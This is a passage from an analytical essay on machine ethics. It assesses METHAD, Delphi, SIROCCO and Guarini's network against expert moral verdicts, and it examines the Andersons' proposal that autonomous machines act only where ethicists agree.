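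| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 92% | 75% |

The two measures can conflict. An output of 0.45 against a target of 0.6 counts as a disagreement although the numbers are close, while an output of 0.55 against a target of 1.0 counts as agreement although the gap is larger.

The fall from 92% to 75% is unsurprising for a network with more weights (54) than original training cases (46). The training set also contained variants of the cases, each with a single value changed, to show the network which answers matter. These help, but they add no new kinds of situation. How good 75% is depends on how often the experts favoured treatment. If they did so in 60% of the cases, a program that always recommended treatment would score 60%. The mental health result is worse than chance, but three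 cases are too few to support a conclusion. Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, say the model approximates their ethicists' answers "fairly well", which is a reasonable description for a pilot.

METHAD's most revealing error occurred during development, in the dilemma that MedEthEx had started with. When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do when they refuse blood, METHAD's output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high. If the target was 0.1, the output was between 0.4 and 0.7, so a doctor who followed the advice would have treated some of these patients against their will. The network had learned this pattern from the many training cases in which a large benefit with few side effects came with a strong recommendation to treat. To correct the error, Meier and colleagues added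 more variants in which autonomy decides the matter. The 92% for refusals in the table is probably due in part to these additions, so it is weaker evidence than the other figures of what the network can learn without such corrections.

### Clauses against weights

One case, the religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic, was enough to give MedEthEx a clause that puts autonomy first, because ILP has to fit every example. METHAD's genetic algorithm minimizes the deviation over the whole set, which a few exceptions hardly affect. The weight METHAD gives autonomy therefore depends partly on how many refusals the textbooks happened to include.

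The same difference can favour METHAD. If an ethicist gives one bad verdict, ILP has to build a clause around it, while a network trained on many cases can still follow the other verdicts closely. Meier and colleagues also argue that logical methods deal in true and false and work poorly when data is not clear-cut, and that twenty interacting factors would require a long list of convoluted rules. This is a good argument for weights in a case like that of a ten-year-old with leukaemia whose parents want to halt chemotherapy because of its side effects. The chance of a cure, the suffering, the child's age and the parents' wishes all matter by degrees, and METHAD recommends continuing, as the ethicists do. But the argument is a poor one in the case of the Jehovah's Witness, because the patient's competent refusal settles the matter. A designer could handle competent refusals with a fixed rule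 instead of the network, although that rule would need exceptions for refusals that endanger someone else.

METHAD provides less explanation than a clause does. It gives the doctor a number, a curve that shows how the number developed, and 54 weights. This is still far more transparent than an ordinary neural network, whose nodes have no assigned meaning. Ethicists can look at the connection between decisional capacity and autonomy and check that it is positive and strong. But a weight, unlike a clause, can't be traced to a single case, and its effect depends on all the other weights. Meier and colleagues concede that the process will always be more opaque than a good discussion among ethicists.

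### What an output of 0.5 means

METHAD's recommendations do not reliably show whether ethicists would disagree, because each training case has one target number, however divided a committee might have been. Suppose that ethicists split evenly over whether to withdraw a feeding tube, but the textbook firmly supports one answer. The target is then close to 0 or 1, and the network learns to give an emphatic answer despite the disagreement. Meier and colleagues suggest that middling values point to borderline cases which need greater scrutiny. A value of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that ethicists would disagree, however, since it may result from strong reasons on both sides, weak reasons on both sides, or a combination of answers unlike any in the training set.

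Graded outputs can therefore hide disagreement or suggest it where none exists. GenEth at least made an ethicist say which feature or degree separates two verdicts. METHAD could similarly show where ethicists differ if its designers recorded each ethicist's verdict separately and trained it to predict the spread of verdicts as well as the average.

The developers tried to avoid the difficulty by choosing their cases. IEAI's *METHAD*, a project description from the Munich institute that funded the work, says the test cases are realistic ones on which there is "a common understanding about the permissible resolutions". This protects the training data to some extent, but it doesn't protect a doctor who enters a case on which no such understanding exists, because the answer will look just like any other.

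### The commentaries

Meier and colleagues' project website, *METHAD*, lists 26 individuals or groups who have commented on the work. The most searching criticism of the program's accuracy comes from Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*. A program that detects lung cancer can outperform radiologists because its training includes scans on which they missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. Ethics has no equivalent of those later tests, so a program trained only on committees' verdicts can at best match the committees. Such a program might still help at night, when no committee can meet, and one trained on the verdicts of many committees might do better than any single committee.

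They also doubt that weights learned from easy cases carry over to hard ones. It is fairly clear that an unconscious adult should have a painful emergency operation that will probably save his life, but much less clear that a child should spend three months in painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life, as in the case of the British baby Charlie Gard. Such cases are hard partly because nobody knows whether the usual trade-off between pain and benefit still applies, but METHAD applies it anyway.

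Demaree-Cotton and colleagues see more promise in METHAD as a prompt for discussion. People often can't say how strongly each consideration influenced their judgement. A committee that disagrees with the program's weight for beneficence has to explain why it would give beneficence more weight, and can then give the patient that explanation. In contested cases, the program could report that one set of weights favours stopping treatment and another favours continuing. This would be a better use of the network than reporting a single number, because it would show what the disagreement is about.

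Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of the inputs are subjective, so two doctors could get different advice about the same patient. They also argue that METHAD leans towards intervening, because it treats an output of exactly 0.5 as approval rather than as neutral, and because it evaluates outcomes twice, once as benefits and once as harms, while leaving out fairness. Such an output must be rare, so the threshold alone can't cause much bias. The early errors on competent refusals, which all favoured treatment, are better evidence of bias. An easy improvement would be for the program to give no advice when its output is near 0.5.

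Their alternative scores the agent, the deed and the consequences separately, with 0 for unknown. At first, they would let machines act only where all three scores point the same way. They also expect that people will put programs like METHAD into care robots and robot surgeons, whatever the designers intended.

Meier and colleagues left out the fourth principle, justice, because libertarian, communitarian, egalitarian and utilitarian theories disagree about how to distribute medical resources, and health systems follow different ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries published quite different guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds. METHAD therefore considers only the individual patient, and the user has to judge whether a treatment costs too much. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, call any omission of justice unethical, since unequal access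 to care affects the decisions the program would advise on.

That goes too far for refusals of treatment, which rarely raise questions of distribution. It is more plausible for futile treatment, where the cost of an occupied bed is often part of the dispute. METHAD agreed with the ethicists on only 60% of those cases, and the lack of a principle of justice may be one reason. But adding one would have meant choosing one theory of justice for everybody, and it is more honest to leave the question to the user.

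Rahimzadeh and colleagues also worry that people will rely on the program too much, because the first evidence they see tends to anchor their later judgement. Sauerbrei and colleagues ask why anyone needs such a tool. They call METHAD a case of "technical sweetness", built without enough thought about what good or harm it could do.

### Why its designers would not let it decide

*Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022), the designers' reply to the commentaries, separates criticism of how they developed METHAD from the wider question of whether anyone should use such systems, according to its abstract on PhilArchive. In their original paper, Meier and colleagues say they intend no unsupervised use in the foreseeable future. They think that no algorithm will ever be fully free of bias, fully transparent or fully under its users' control, so people must be able to override it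 and appeal against its advice. The twenty questions may also omit something that matters in a particular case. They also ask whether medicine could give up the bond between patient and staff in ethical decisions. For now they suggest using METHAD to teach students and to give informal guidance on matters too minor for a committee.

They do leave open the possibility that machines will one day replace human judgement in some settings, such as emergencies that require more decisions than people can make in time. Rahimzadeh and colleagues reject this outright.

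Cost may determine whether programs replace human ethicists before philosophers settle whether they should. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman predicts that if hospitals can buy an ethics program off the shelf, "the role of a human clinical ethicist may go away", most likely in small hospitals that have no full-time ethicist. In such a hospital, a program designed only to advise may be the staff's sole source of ethical advice.

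In *Computer programs for moral advice*, Lindblom and Gustavsson (2026) give a more basic reason for caution when they warn against confusing prediction with judgement. METHAD predicts what a committee would say, and in some of its training cases the target was itself the ethics team's prediction of this. A doctor who reads 0.13 as "treating this patient would be wrong" mistakes a prediction for a judgement. The same warning applies to MedEthEx, but the doctor can at least find a reason in its clauses and accept or reject it.

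### Chatbots on the same dilemmas

ChatGPT appeared eight months after METHAD. It accepts a case described in ordinary language and replies in ordinary language, with reasons. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares the two, starting from a test that Rahimzadeh and colleagues published in 2023. In the test case, a woman 36 weeks pregnant refuses a caesarean section that her obstetrician considers necessary for her and the baby. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles and handled beneficence and justice well. But its answer repeatedly conflated what the patient wanted with what was medically indicated. It also implied that overriding her wishes for her own sake was ethically equivalent to overriding them for the baby's. In Meier's view, only the baby's life could justify overriding them, so ChatGPT had failed on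 the same kind of case as METHAD, in which a competent patient's refusal affects only the patient.

That was a single case, tested on an early model, and Meier warns against assuming that later models have the same fault. He sees a more lasting difference in that the reasons a chatbot gives may not be the ones that produced its answer, whereas METHAD's number does come from its weights. Commercial chatbots also often list arguments without recommending anything, which may be no help to a doctor who has to act.

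Later studies have been larger, but agreement with a regulation or with other people's preferences is not the same as agreement with an ethics committee. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, for conformity with one country's rules, using 986 questions drawn from 168 articles of Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics. All eight were poor at citing the relevant rules and at expressing empathy, and the study concludes that they are unsafe to counsel patients on their own.

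*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that when principles conflict, models put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. METHAD leaves the choice between conflicting principles to its user because there is no consensus on it. GPT-4.1 wrote all the study's cases, so they may reflect what that model treats as a dilemma. The study doesn't show whether the models' preferences are appropriate. The next step is for clinical ethicists and specialists in rare diseases to judge the same cases, and work with hospital ethics committees has begun.

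Research of this kind is still new. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how models and people allocate kidneys and is, by its own account, among the first studies to measure agreement between the two on medical dilemmas. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* assembled 60 dilemmas because no widely shared benchmark measured how much models differ in their advice.

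Meier considers METHAD's 75% far too low for clinical use and would leave real decisions to people for now. His ideal adviser would combine METHAD's definite number with a chatbot's written justification. Joining the two would not be enough, because a paragraph that a chatbot wrote to accompany METHAD's 0.13 might be persuasive but unrelated to the weights that produced the number.

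## Systems that learn verdicts without stated duties: Guarini's network and Delphi

METHAD replaced the Andersons' clauses with weights, but a doctor still has to rate the benefit, the harm and the patient's capacity before it can recommend anything. Some researchers have dropped this step by training a neural network on descriptions of cases and their verdicts, without listing duties or scoring actions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, uses the standard names for these approaches. Top-down systems start from an ethical theory, bottom-up systems learn from examples, and hybrids do both. MedEthEx is a hybrid because its designers supplied the duties and the program learned how to weigh them.

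### A network for killing and letting die

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify cases of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable. He wanted to examine a suggestion by Dancy, the particularist, that neural networks could help explain how people judge cases without using moral principles.

The cases differ in motive and consequence. Jill may kill Jack in self-defence, for example, or let him die to make money. Guarini used a simple recurrent network, which takes in a case one element at a time: who acts, what she does, to whom, and why or with what result. At each step the network combines the new element, x, with its own previous state, h:

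h(t) = S( W·x(t) + U·h(t − 1) )

S is an S-shaped curve like METHAD's, and W and U are tables of weights. After the network processes the last element, another set of weights turns the final state into a verdict. Training adjusts all the weights until the outputs come close to the verdicts supplied with the cases.

The trained network gave plausible verdicts on various cases that were not in its training data. This is modest evidence because the new cases recombined a few familiar acts, motives and consequences. The evidence from MedEthEx is modest for much the same reason.

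A toy network shows why Dancy found the idea attractive. Its two inputs record whether an act gives the agent pleasure and whether the act is torture. A hidden unit switches on only when both are present. Pleasure adds 1 to the score, torture subtracts 2 and the hidden unit subtracts 3.

| Pleasure | Torture | Hidden unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | off | 0 |
| yes | no | off | +1 |
| no | yes | off | −2 |
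| yes | yes | on | −4 |

Pleasure raises the score of an ordinary act by 1 but lowers the score of torture by 2, so it doesn't consistently count for or against an act. But one can name the hidden unit "enjoying another person's suffering", which always counts against an act. An ethicist using GenEth would add that feature by hand.

Guarini's later paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* questions whether such networks support Dancy's view and emphasizes "surveyable" standards, which are short and simple enough for a person to take in. Guarini analysed how a trained network grouped its cases and found that such standards, each naming something that counts for or against an act, helped to explain the groups. A particularist can reply that a network with billions of weights may contain nothing that anyone could state so simply.

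In 2006, Guarini conceded to Dancy that a system may be able to classify many cases without consulting principles, but he did not think the same was true of *re*classifying them. Suppose a system is trained on the verdicts that killing a rival for money is wrong but letting him die for money is acceptable. Someone who doubts this can use the two as contrast cases, which differ in only one respect. Either the difference between killing and letting die justifies the different verdicts, or one verdict has to change. Either answer is a general claim about killing and letting die, which she can test on other pairs of cases.

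The network can't do any of this. It fits whatever verdicts it receives, so a person has to notice any mistake, correct the verdict and retrain the network. Guarini argued that designers who build a machine that cannot reconsider its initial training assume they got everything right. This is a good argument for principles, but it doesn't show that the machine itself must contain them, since an ethicist could use them to correct the training data.

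### SIROCCO: precedents without a verdict

SIROCCO, a program for engineering ethics, also works from cases, but its user can see which ones. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) addresses the gap between abstract principles and concrete facts. For example, the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first, but it does not specify how serious a danger must be or how sure the engineer must be of it. McLaren thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to define such principles precisely enough for a program to deduce verdicts from them. But experts who explain a decision often link a principle to particular facts of the case. McLaren calls a collection of these links an extensional definition because it defines the principle by its instances.

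SIROCCO takes its links from decisions by the society's ethics board. Suppose an engineer is inspecting the structure of a block of flats when the owner tells her in confidence that the wiring is unsafe. She enters the events in order, using a restricted vocabulary. The program searches for past cases with similar facts, compares their sequences of events with hers more closely, and lists the precedents and articles of the code that seem relevant. It might return one article on public safety and another on confidentiality. McLaren left people to decide which prevails.

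The engineer using SIROCCO can read a precedent and see that the danger there was more certain than in her own case. This makes SIROCCO's output easier to challenge than that of any other system discussed here. But SIROCCO does not solve Ross's problem, because precedents can conflict just as duties do.

### Delphi: a textbook written by crowdworkers

By contrast, Delphi gives a verdict on almost any sentence but no precedent for it. The Allen Institute for AI opened it to the public in October 2021, and people sent it more than four million queries. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) explain that they started with a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that had already been trained to answer common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples of moral judgements. A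 user can describe an action and receive a short verdict such as "it's rude", or enter a moral statement and receive agreement or disagreement.

Nearly 90% of the examples come from one earlier dataset, Social Chemistry. Its everyday situations come from two Reddit forums (one where people ask whether they have behaved badly), an advice column and a set of short stories. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about these situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. The other examples come from short stories with a moral and an immoral action, social media posts marked for offensiveness, pairs of actions to compare, and simple scenarios chosen to avoid divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

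The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many judgements people made. Jiang and colleagues turned each Social Chemistry action into four examples: a statement and a question, each with and without the action's background. They also wrote the rule itself both correctly and with its verdict reversed, to teach the model to agree and disagree. They expanded the other sources in similar ways. Counting each action once leaves roughly 290,000 judgements, plus 28,000 comparisons between two actions. That is still far more than the four cases used to train MedEthEx.

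In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the judges as primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. These workers did not have to be ethicists or know anything about a case beyond its description.

### What 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gives the correct judgement on 92.8% of examples kept out of its training. That figure appears to be the average of its scores on two kinds of query. For each kind, crowdworkers checked 1,000 of Delphi's answers, with three workers per answer. By majority vote, they found 91.2% of its verdicts on actions and 94.3% of its responses to statements plausible.

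Automatic scores against the original labels show which parts of the task are harder:

| Task | Delphi | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Call an action good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Call an action bad or not bad | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a moral statement | 98.0% | 50.0% |

Much of Delphi's error comes from confusing "good" with "discretionary", which means that the choice is up to the person. Such mistakes often matter little. The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because many of the false statements are true ones with the judgement reversed, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others".

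GPT-4 scored 79.5% without being given any examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip language models to predict moral judgements. But part of the gap between GPT-4 and Delphi must come from GPT-4's unfamiliarity with this dataset. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, which can hardly have taught it much about morality. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, about 1,400 examples, so its underlying language model had evidently learned much of what the task requires before it was trained on the Norm Bank.

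Delphi responds well to many changes of context. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test this ability, it was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the best result from GPT-3. A care robot with seven duties could not represent most of these situations.

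### Published failures

Delphi's openness to any wording also leads to mistakes that few people would make. Jiang and colleagues report that it accepted practising the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It condemned torturing a cat in secret but accepted torturing one "if others don't see it". It called genocide wrong but "okay" if it creates jobs. The researchers suggest that harmless phrases which usually accompany good actions can flip a verdict.

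Users quickly found more questionable answers. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable but spending $15 billion as wasteful, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Other answers were racist or sexist, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

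Jiang and colleagues measured Delphi's bias by combining 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of the 8,094 combinations, and in about 6% of those that concerned wealth or class. Some of these errors may reflect actual conditions, since "poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a factual claim. Changing "have" to "should have" cut the overall error rate to 0.2%. The remaining errors, such as those about homeless people and North Koreans, are harder to excuse. Delphi also accepted eating with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean.

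The researchers tried two repairs. They retrained Delphi with crowdworkers' answers to 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about race, gender and other identities. This roughly halved the 1.3%. They also built a hybrid version that adds rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, a critic of the four medical principles. The hybrid collects Delphi's judgements on the original sentence, its parts and paraphrases of it, adds judgements from rules such as "do not kill", and marks which ones contradict each other. It then looks for the best set of judgements to keep and takes a majority vote within that set.

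The scoring of that set limits what the rules can do. The program earns 3 points for keeping a judgement on the whole sentence or a paraphrase, and 1 for keeping a judgement on a part or from a rule. It also earns 1 point for each contradiction between two judgements if it drops at least one of them. Dropping a rule therefore loses 1 point and gains 1 for every judgement still in the set that the rule contradicts, so the program drops any rule that contradicts two of them. If Delphi makes the same mistake about a sentence and its paraphrases, the program can drop the rule against killing. The hybrid raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult queries from the public but lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Users can also see which judgements led to the verdict.

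### Whether a prediction becomes a prescription

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) call any system like Delphi "unsafe at any accuracy". They published an earlier version of their criticism, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), soon after Delphi appeared, and Jiang and colleagues answered it when they revised their paper on Delphi.

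The dispute is about what Delphi's answers mean. Jiang and colleagues call the system descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people think and does not prescribe what anyone ought to do. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be, so a machine that generates new judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them.

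The comparison with a survey is weak as long as Delphi answers "it's wrong". A survey reports how many people in a given country gave each answer to a question they were asked, whereas Delphi answers a question that perhaps nobody has considered, and its answer doesn't mention the crowdworkers. But Talat and colleagues go too far in holding that every such system must prescribe. A program that displayed "about 70% of American crowdworkers would probably call this rude" would be predicting, even if some users took it as advice.

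Delphi's training could in principle teach it to estimate the share of people who would call an act wrong. As Talat and colleagues explain, this training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the verdict that a person chose. If a share q of people call an act wrong, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of exactly q. A perfectly trained model would therefore give "wrong" a probability of 0.55 when 55% of the judges condemn an act and 0.99 when 99% do. If users saw only the most likely answer, they would see "it's wrong" in both cases and could not tell a close vote from a consensus.

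Talat and colleagues also object to what they call the tyranny of the mean. The average of fairgoers' guesses at an ox's weight comes close to the true weight, but Talat and colleagues deny that morality has a measurable answer of this kind. In parts of Europe a majority is hostile to Roma people, and a model trained on local opinion could reproduce that hostility. Societies gave up earlier prejudices because dissenters argued with the majority. When a model turns majority opinion into verdicts, dissenters have nobody to argue with, and the crowdworkers do not know how their answers have been used.

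Jiang and colleagues use almost the same example on the other side. If there are objective moral truths, averaging many judgements may approach them, just as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. But this works only if people's errors are independent. Suppose each guess contains a shared bias b and an individual error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of n guesses is then

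b² + σ²/n

More guesses shrink the second term but don't change the first. A prejudice shared by the whole crowd is part of the first term, so enlarging the dataset won't remove it. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowds share prejudices, so they want top-down principles as well.

They have a better answer to the charge that conflicting judgements are useless as a basis for ethics, which is that reflective equilibrium is a method for reconciling such judgements. They add that Delphi does not itself reconcile them.

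That admission weakens their claim to be scaling up Rawls's 1951 procedure. Delphi relaxes his tests for competent judges and produces no principles that people could discuss and accept. Talat and colleagues also point out that some of its verdicts aren't moral ones, such as that it is "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy. Under Rawls's procedure, people would at least have had a chance to notice that these verdicts weren't moral.

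Researchers still mostly test moral ability as Delphi was tested, by checking whether models match human judgements on curated scenarios. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found this focus in a survey of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models.

### The Andersons' objection to opaque learning

On their website, Machine Ethics, the Andersons say they want a principle that lets a system "determine and defend" its actions. They object to neural networks because such networks cannot give reasoned arguments for their answers. MedEthEx can cite a clause, but Delphi's "it's rude" is only a slightly more detailed verdict, with no reason given. Jiang and colleagues themselves call Delphi opaque.

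The objection doesn't apply to SIROCCO. It applies less to Guarini's small network, whose workings he could partly describe, and less to the hybrid Delphi, although a list of votes is still not an argument. A clause is not a complete explanation either, since it can't justify the scores it starts from.

Ross might have been less troubled, since a network that gives verdicts without a rule is closer than GenEth to his reliance on perception. But a person who accepts drumming at 12:15 and condemns it at 12:30 has to find a difference or change her mind if asked why, whereas Delphi's users can only try another wording. Its designers cannot rule out such inconsistencies by testing, because nobody can list all the sentences that people might type into it. MedEthEx has only 18 possible cases, and an ethicist can check them all in an afternoon.

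Opacity is therefore a stronger objection to a machine that acts on its verdicts than to one that helps people with a narrower job. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose among possible sentences for a story, a task in which a mistake only makes the story worse. Human readers rated the results as more considerate than those of other methods. The researchers say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's ethical decisions.

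Even with better explanations, it would be unclear whose agreement the verdicts reflect. To test the hybrid version, Jiang and colleagues separated queries on which all five crowdworkers agreed from those on which they differed. A designer could use such data to keep a machine silent when opinion is divided. But five crowdworkers may agree about withdrawing a feeding tube because none of them knows the arguments that divide bioethicists. The public may also disagree about something that specialists regard as settled. The Andersons asked few ethicists, but more crowd data could not have replaced those ethicists' answers.

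## The proposal that machines act only where ethicists agree

The Andersons think a machine should not decide matters on which ethicists disagree about what is right. In 2014, they wrote that machines should not make decisions where there is "genuine disagreement among ethicists about what is ethically correct". A year later, they ruled out decisions on which there is "no consensus at present". In *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics* (2016), Susan Leigh Anderson limited autonomous machines to "areas where there is agreement among ethicists about what constitutes acceptable behavior".

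These versions set different rules. Suppose a home robot hears a violent quarrel next door, and no ethicist has ever considered whether such a robot should call the police. The 2014 version lets the robot decide because no ethicists disagree, but the 2015 version does not, because none have agreed. The 2016 version is looser in another respect, because ethicists may disagree about whether a robot should remind a patient once or twice before it calls a nurse, yet agree that both are acceptable.

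The requirement has some support outside the Andersons' own work. A press article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Can we trust robots to make moral decisions?* reports that Anderson and the other professors interviewed for it all wanted to keep machines out of morally controversial areas.

### Four arguments for the requirement

The papers of 2014 and 2015 assert the requirement with hardly any argument, and the 2016 article gives it one sentence. But one can put together four arguments from the Andersons' work and from later writing on moral disagreement. One is about learning:

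1. A program learns an ethical principle from cases on which ethicists agree.
2. Where ethicists disagree, there are no such cases.
3. So no program can learn a principle for those matters.
4. So machines should not decide them.

The last step doesn't follow, because step 3 limits what a program can learn and doesn't limit what a machine may do. A hospital could program a robot to follow a law on patient confidentiality that ethicists still argue about, without the robot having to learn any principle. The argument also needs the premise that machines may act only on principles that ethicists agree on, which is nearly the same as the requirement itself.

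The starting point is also doubtful. Inductive logic programming needs verdicts that don't contradict each other, and one ethicist can supply those, as one did for MedEthEx. Anderson and Anderson also suggested in 2014 that a program might attach a degree of certainty to each clause, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind its training cases. Such a program could learn from a case that split ethicists seven to three, though its designers would still have to decide whether 70% agreement is enough for a machine to act on.

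A better argument concerns who has the right to settle a dispute:

1. A machine that acts on a contested question imposes one answer on people who reasonably reject it.
2. Nobody is entitled to impose such an answer.
3. So nobody should build a machine that does.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov defend a related view, which MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises. They examined three ways of giving AI systems values: polling the public, training on people's ratings of answers, and training on a written list of principles. They concluded that none of these provides sufficient grounds for believing a morally controversial output, or provides the political legitimacy to impose it.

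Doctors act on contested views every day, and the best reason for treating machines differently is scale. A patient can argue with a doctor or find another one, whereas a manufacturer's rule takes effect in thousands of homes at once. This is a serious reason for caution, but it supports requiring a fair procedure for choosing the rule, rather than the Andersons' requirement that ethicists agree. A consensus of ethicists is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. Agreement among ethicists does not entitle them to impose their answer on everyone else, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the prior questions of who counts as a moral expert and how anyone should decide that. A parliament that passes a law after public debate also has some authority to settle a question even if ethicists go on disagreeing.

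Susan Leigh Anderson's own argument, in 2016, is about backlash:

1. A machine that acts on a contested view will outrage some people.
2. Their outrage may turn the public against all autonomous machines, including useful and uncontroversial ones.
3. Losing those machines would cost more than keeping machines out of contested matters.
4. So we should keep them out.

Here the conclusion does follow if the premises are true, but the premises are predictions, and she gives no evidence for them. They are predictions about the public, so the disagreement that matters is the public's. Even if all ethicists agreed that a care robot should report a relative who bullies the patient, families might refuse to have such a robot in the house. A robot that does nothing while someone comes to harm could also cause a backlash.

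The remaining argument is that the requirement costs little:

1. People agree more about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another.
2. So ethicists will probably agree about most of what autonomous machines are likely to do.
3. So the requirement rules out little that would be useful.

This can't establish the requirement alone, because a rule with few drawbacks may still serve no purpose. But if the drawbacks are small, a modest reason for the rule is enough. The first premise has some merit. A robot has no career or family of its own to weigh against a patient's needs, which removes one common source of dispute. Anderson adds that we will not want to build machines with the human habit of favouring oneself and one's own group.

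But a machine often has to choose between people. She mentions that a search and rescue robot must consider how many victims are in an area and how likely they are to survive. Suppose it can reach either one victim with a 90% chance of survival or three victims with a 40% chance each. Going to the three saves 1.2 lives on average, and going to the one saves 0.9. Some ethicists would send the robot to the three. Others would object that the single victim loses a nearly certain rescue only because she is alone. METHAD's designers left justice out of their program because of disagreements like this one. The claim that people agree about how machines should act is most plausible when a robot has only one person to look after.

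### What counts as agreement

Ethicists can agree on a verdict for different reasons. Suppose two of them think that a robot should call a nurse when a confused patient refuses insulin. One thinks that his confusion makes the refusal invalid. The other thinks that the danger justifies the call whatever his state of mind. They will disagree about a clear-headed patient who refuses. Agreement on the verdict is enough if the machine only has to act in the original case, but the ethicists also need to agree on the reasons if a program is going to generalise from it. GenEth can detect the difference because its input includes the relevant features as well as the verdict, but the requirement as worded mentions only what is ethically correct.

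The Andersons want the agreement of ethicists because ethics, as Susan Leigh Anderson puts it, "goes far beyond laypersons' intuitions". They don't specify whether "ethicists" includes theologians, hospital chaplains or philosophers from other traditions. A panel of American bioethicists might agree that a doctor should tell the patient a diagnosis before telling the family, while a panel from a country where families usually make medical decisions together might not.

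They also don't say how large a majority has to be. In the Ethical Turing Test, they counted a majority of five ethicists as a consensus, but five people choosing between two answers always produce a majority. The table shows how often a randomly chosen panel of five would favour an answer at different levels of support in the whole profession.

| Share of the profession in favour | At least three of five in favour | All five in favour |
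|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 75% | 90% | 24% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |

An answer that only 60% of ethicists accept would win a majority on two out of three panels. Unanimity is much better evidence of agreement, but requiring it would exclude four in ten of the answers that 90% of ethicists accept. A larger panel makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. If at least 18 of 20 ethicists have to agree, an answer with 60% support passes less than 1% of the time, and one with 95% support passes 92% of the time.

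It is also unclear whether ethicists have to agree about a whole area or about each decision. The 2016 version refers to areas. If one contested case is enough to rule out an area, the Andersons could not use a robot in elder care at all, since some patients refuse treatment for religious reasons. If general agreement is enough to allow robots in an area, the robot will make decisions about these patients even though ethicists disagree about what it should do. Requiring agreement on each decision avoids both results, but then the machine has to recognise contested cases.

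### From agreed cases to cases nobody has discussed

A learned principle gives answers in cases that no ethicist has considered. The Andersons value this, and call such answers provisional. But it also means that a machine could meet the requirement of agreement among ethicists in every training case and still violate it as soon as it is put to use.

The driver who is mildly over the speed limit is an example. GenEth's speed clause makes the car take control from him, but the agreed cases don't settle whether it should. Ethicists who would stop a driver far over the limit may not want to stop this one. The case of the driver who changes to a clear lane doesn't show that the car should leave him alone either, because taking control in that case would not have improved compliance with the speed limit.

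A designer could prevent this with a stricter test. The machine would act on its own only if its action does at least as well on every duty differential as the better action did in some agreed case. Otherwise it would hand the decision to a person. Under this test, MedEthEx would hand the doctor only the two cases in which it had to guess. The driving principle covers five duties but was learned from only six cases, so the car would hand over decisions far more often until ethicists supplied more verdicts.

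This brings the machine's behaviour much closer to meeting the requirement, but the machine still can't detect a dispute about the scores. If ethicists disagree about whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, someone has to enter a number, and the machine then treats the case as one on which ethicists agree.

### When a machine cannot stand aside

Handing over a decision also takes time and requires someone to hand it to. Suppose a clear-headed patient refuses a drug at three in the morning and tells his care robot to keep the refusal private. He will come to serious harm by five, and ethicists disagree about whether the robot should alert the nurse. The robot acts on one side's view if it stays silent, and on the other's if it goes against the patient's request and alerts the nurse so that she can decide. Hooker and Kim had pointed out that for a machine already in operation, doing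 nothing is also a choice.

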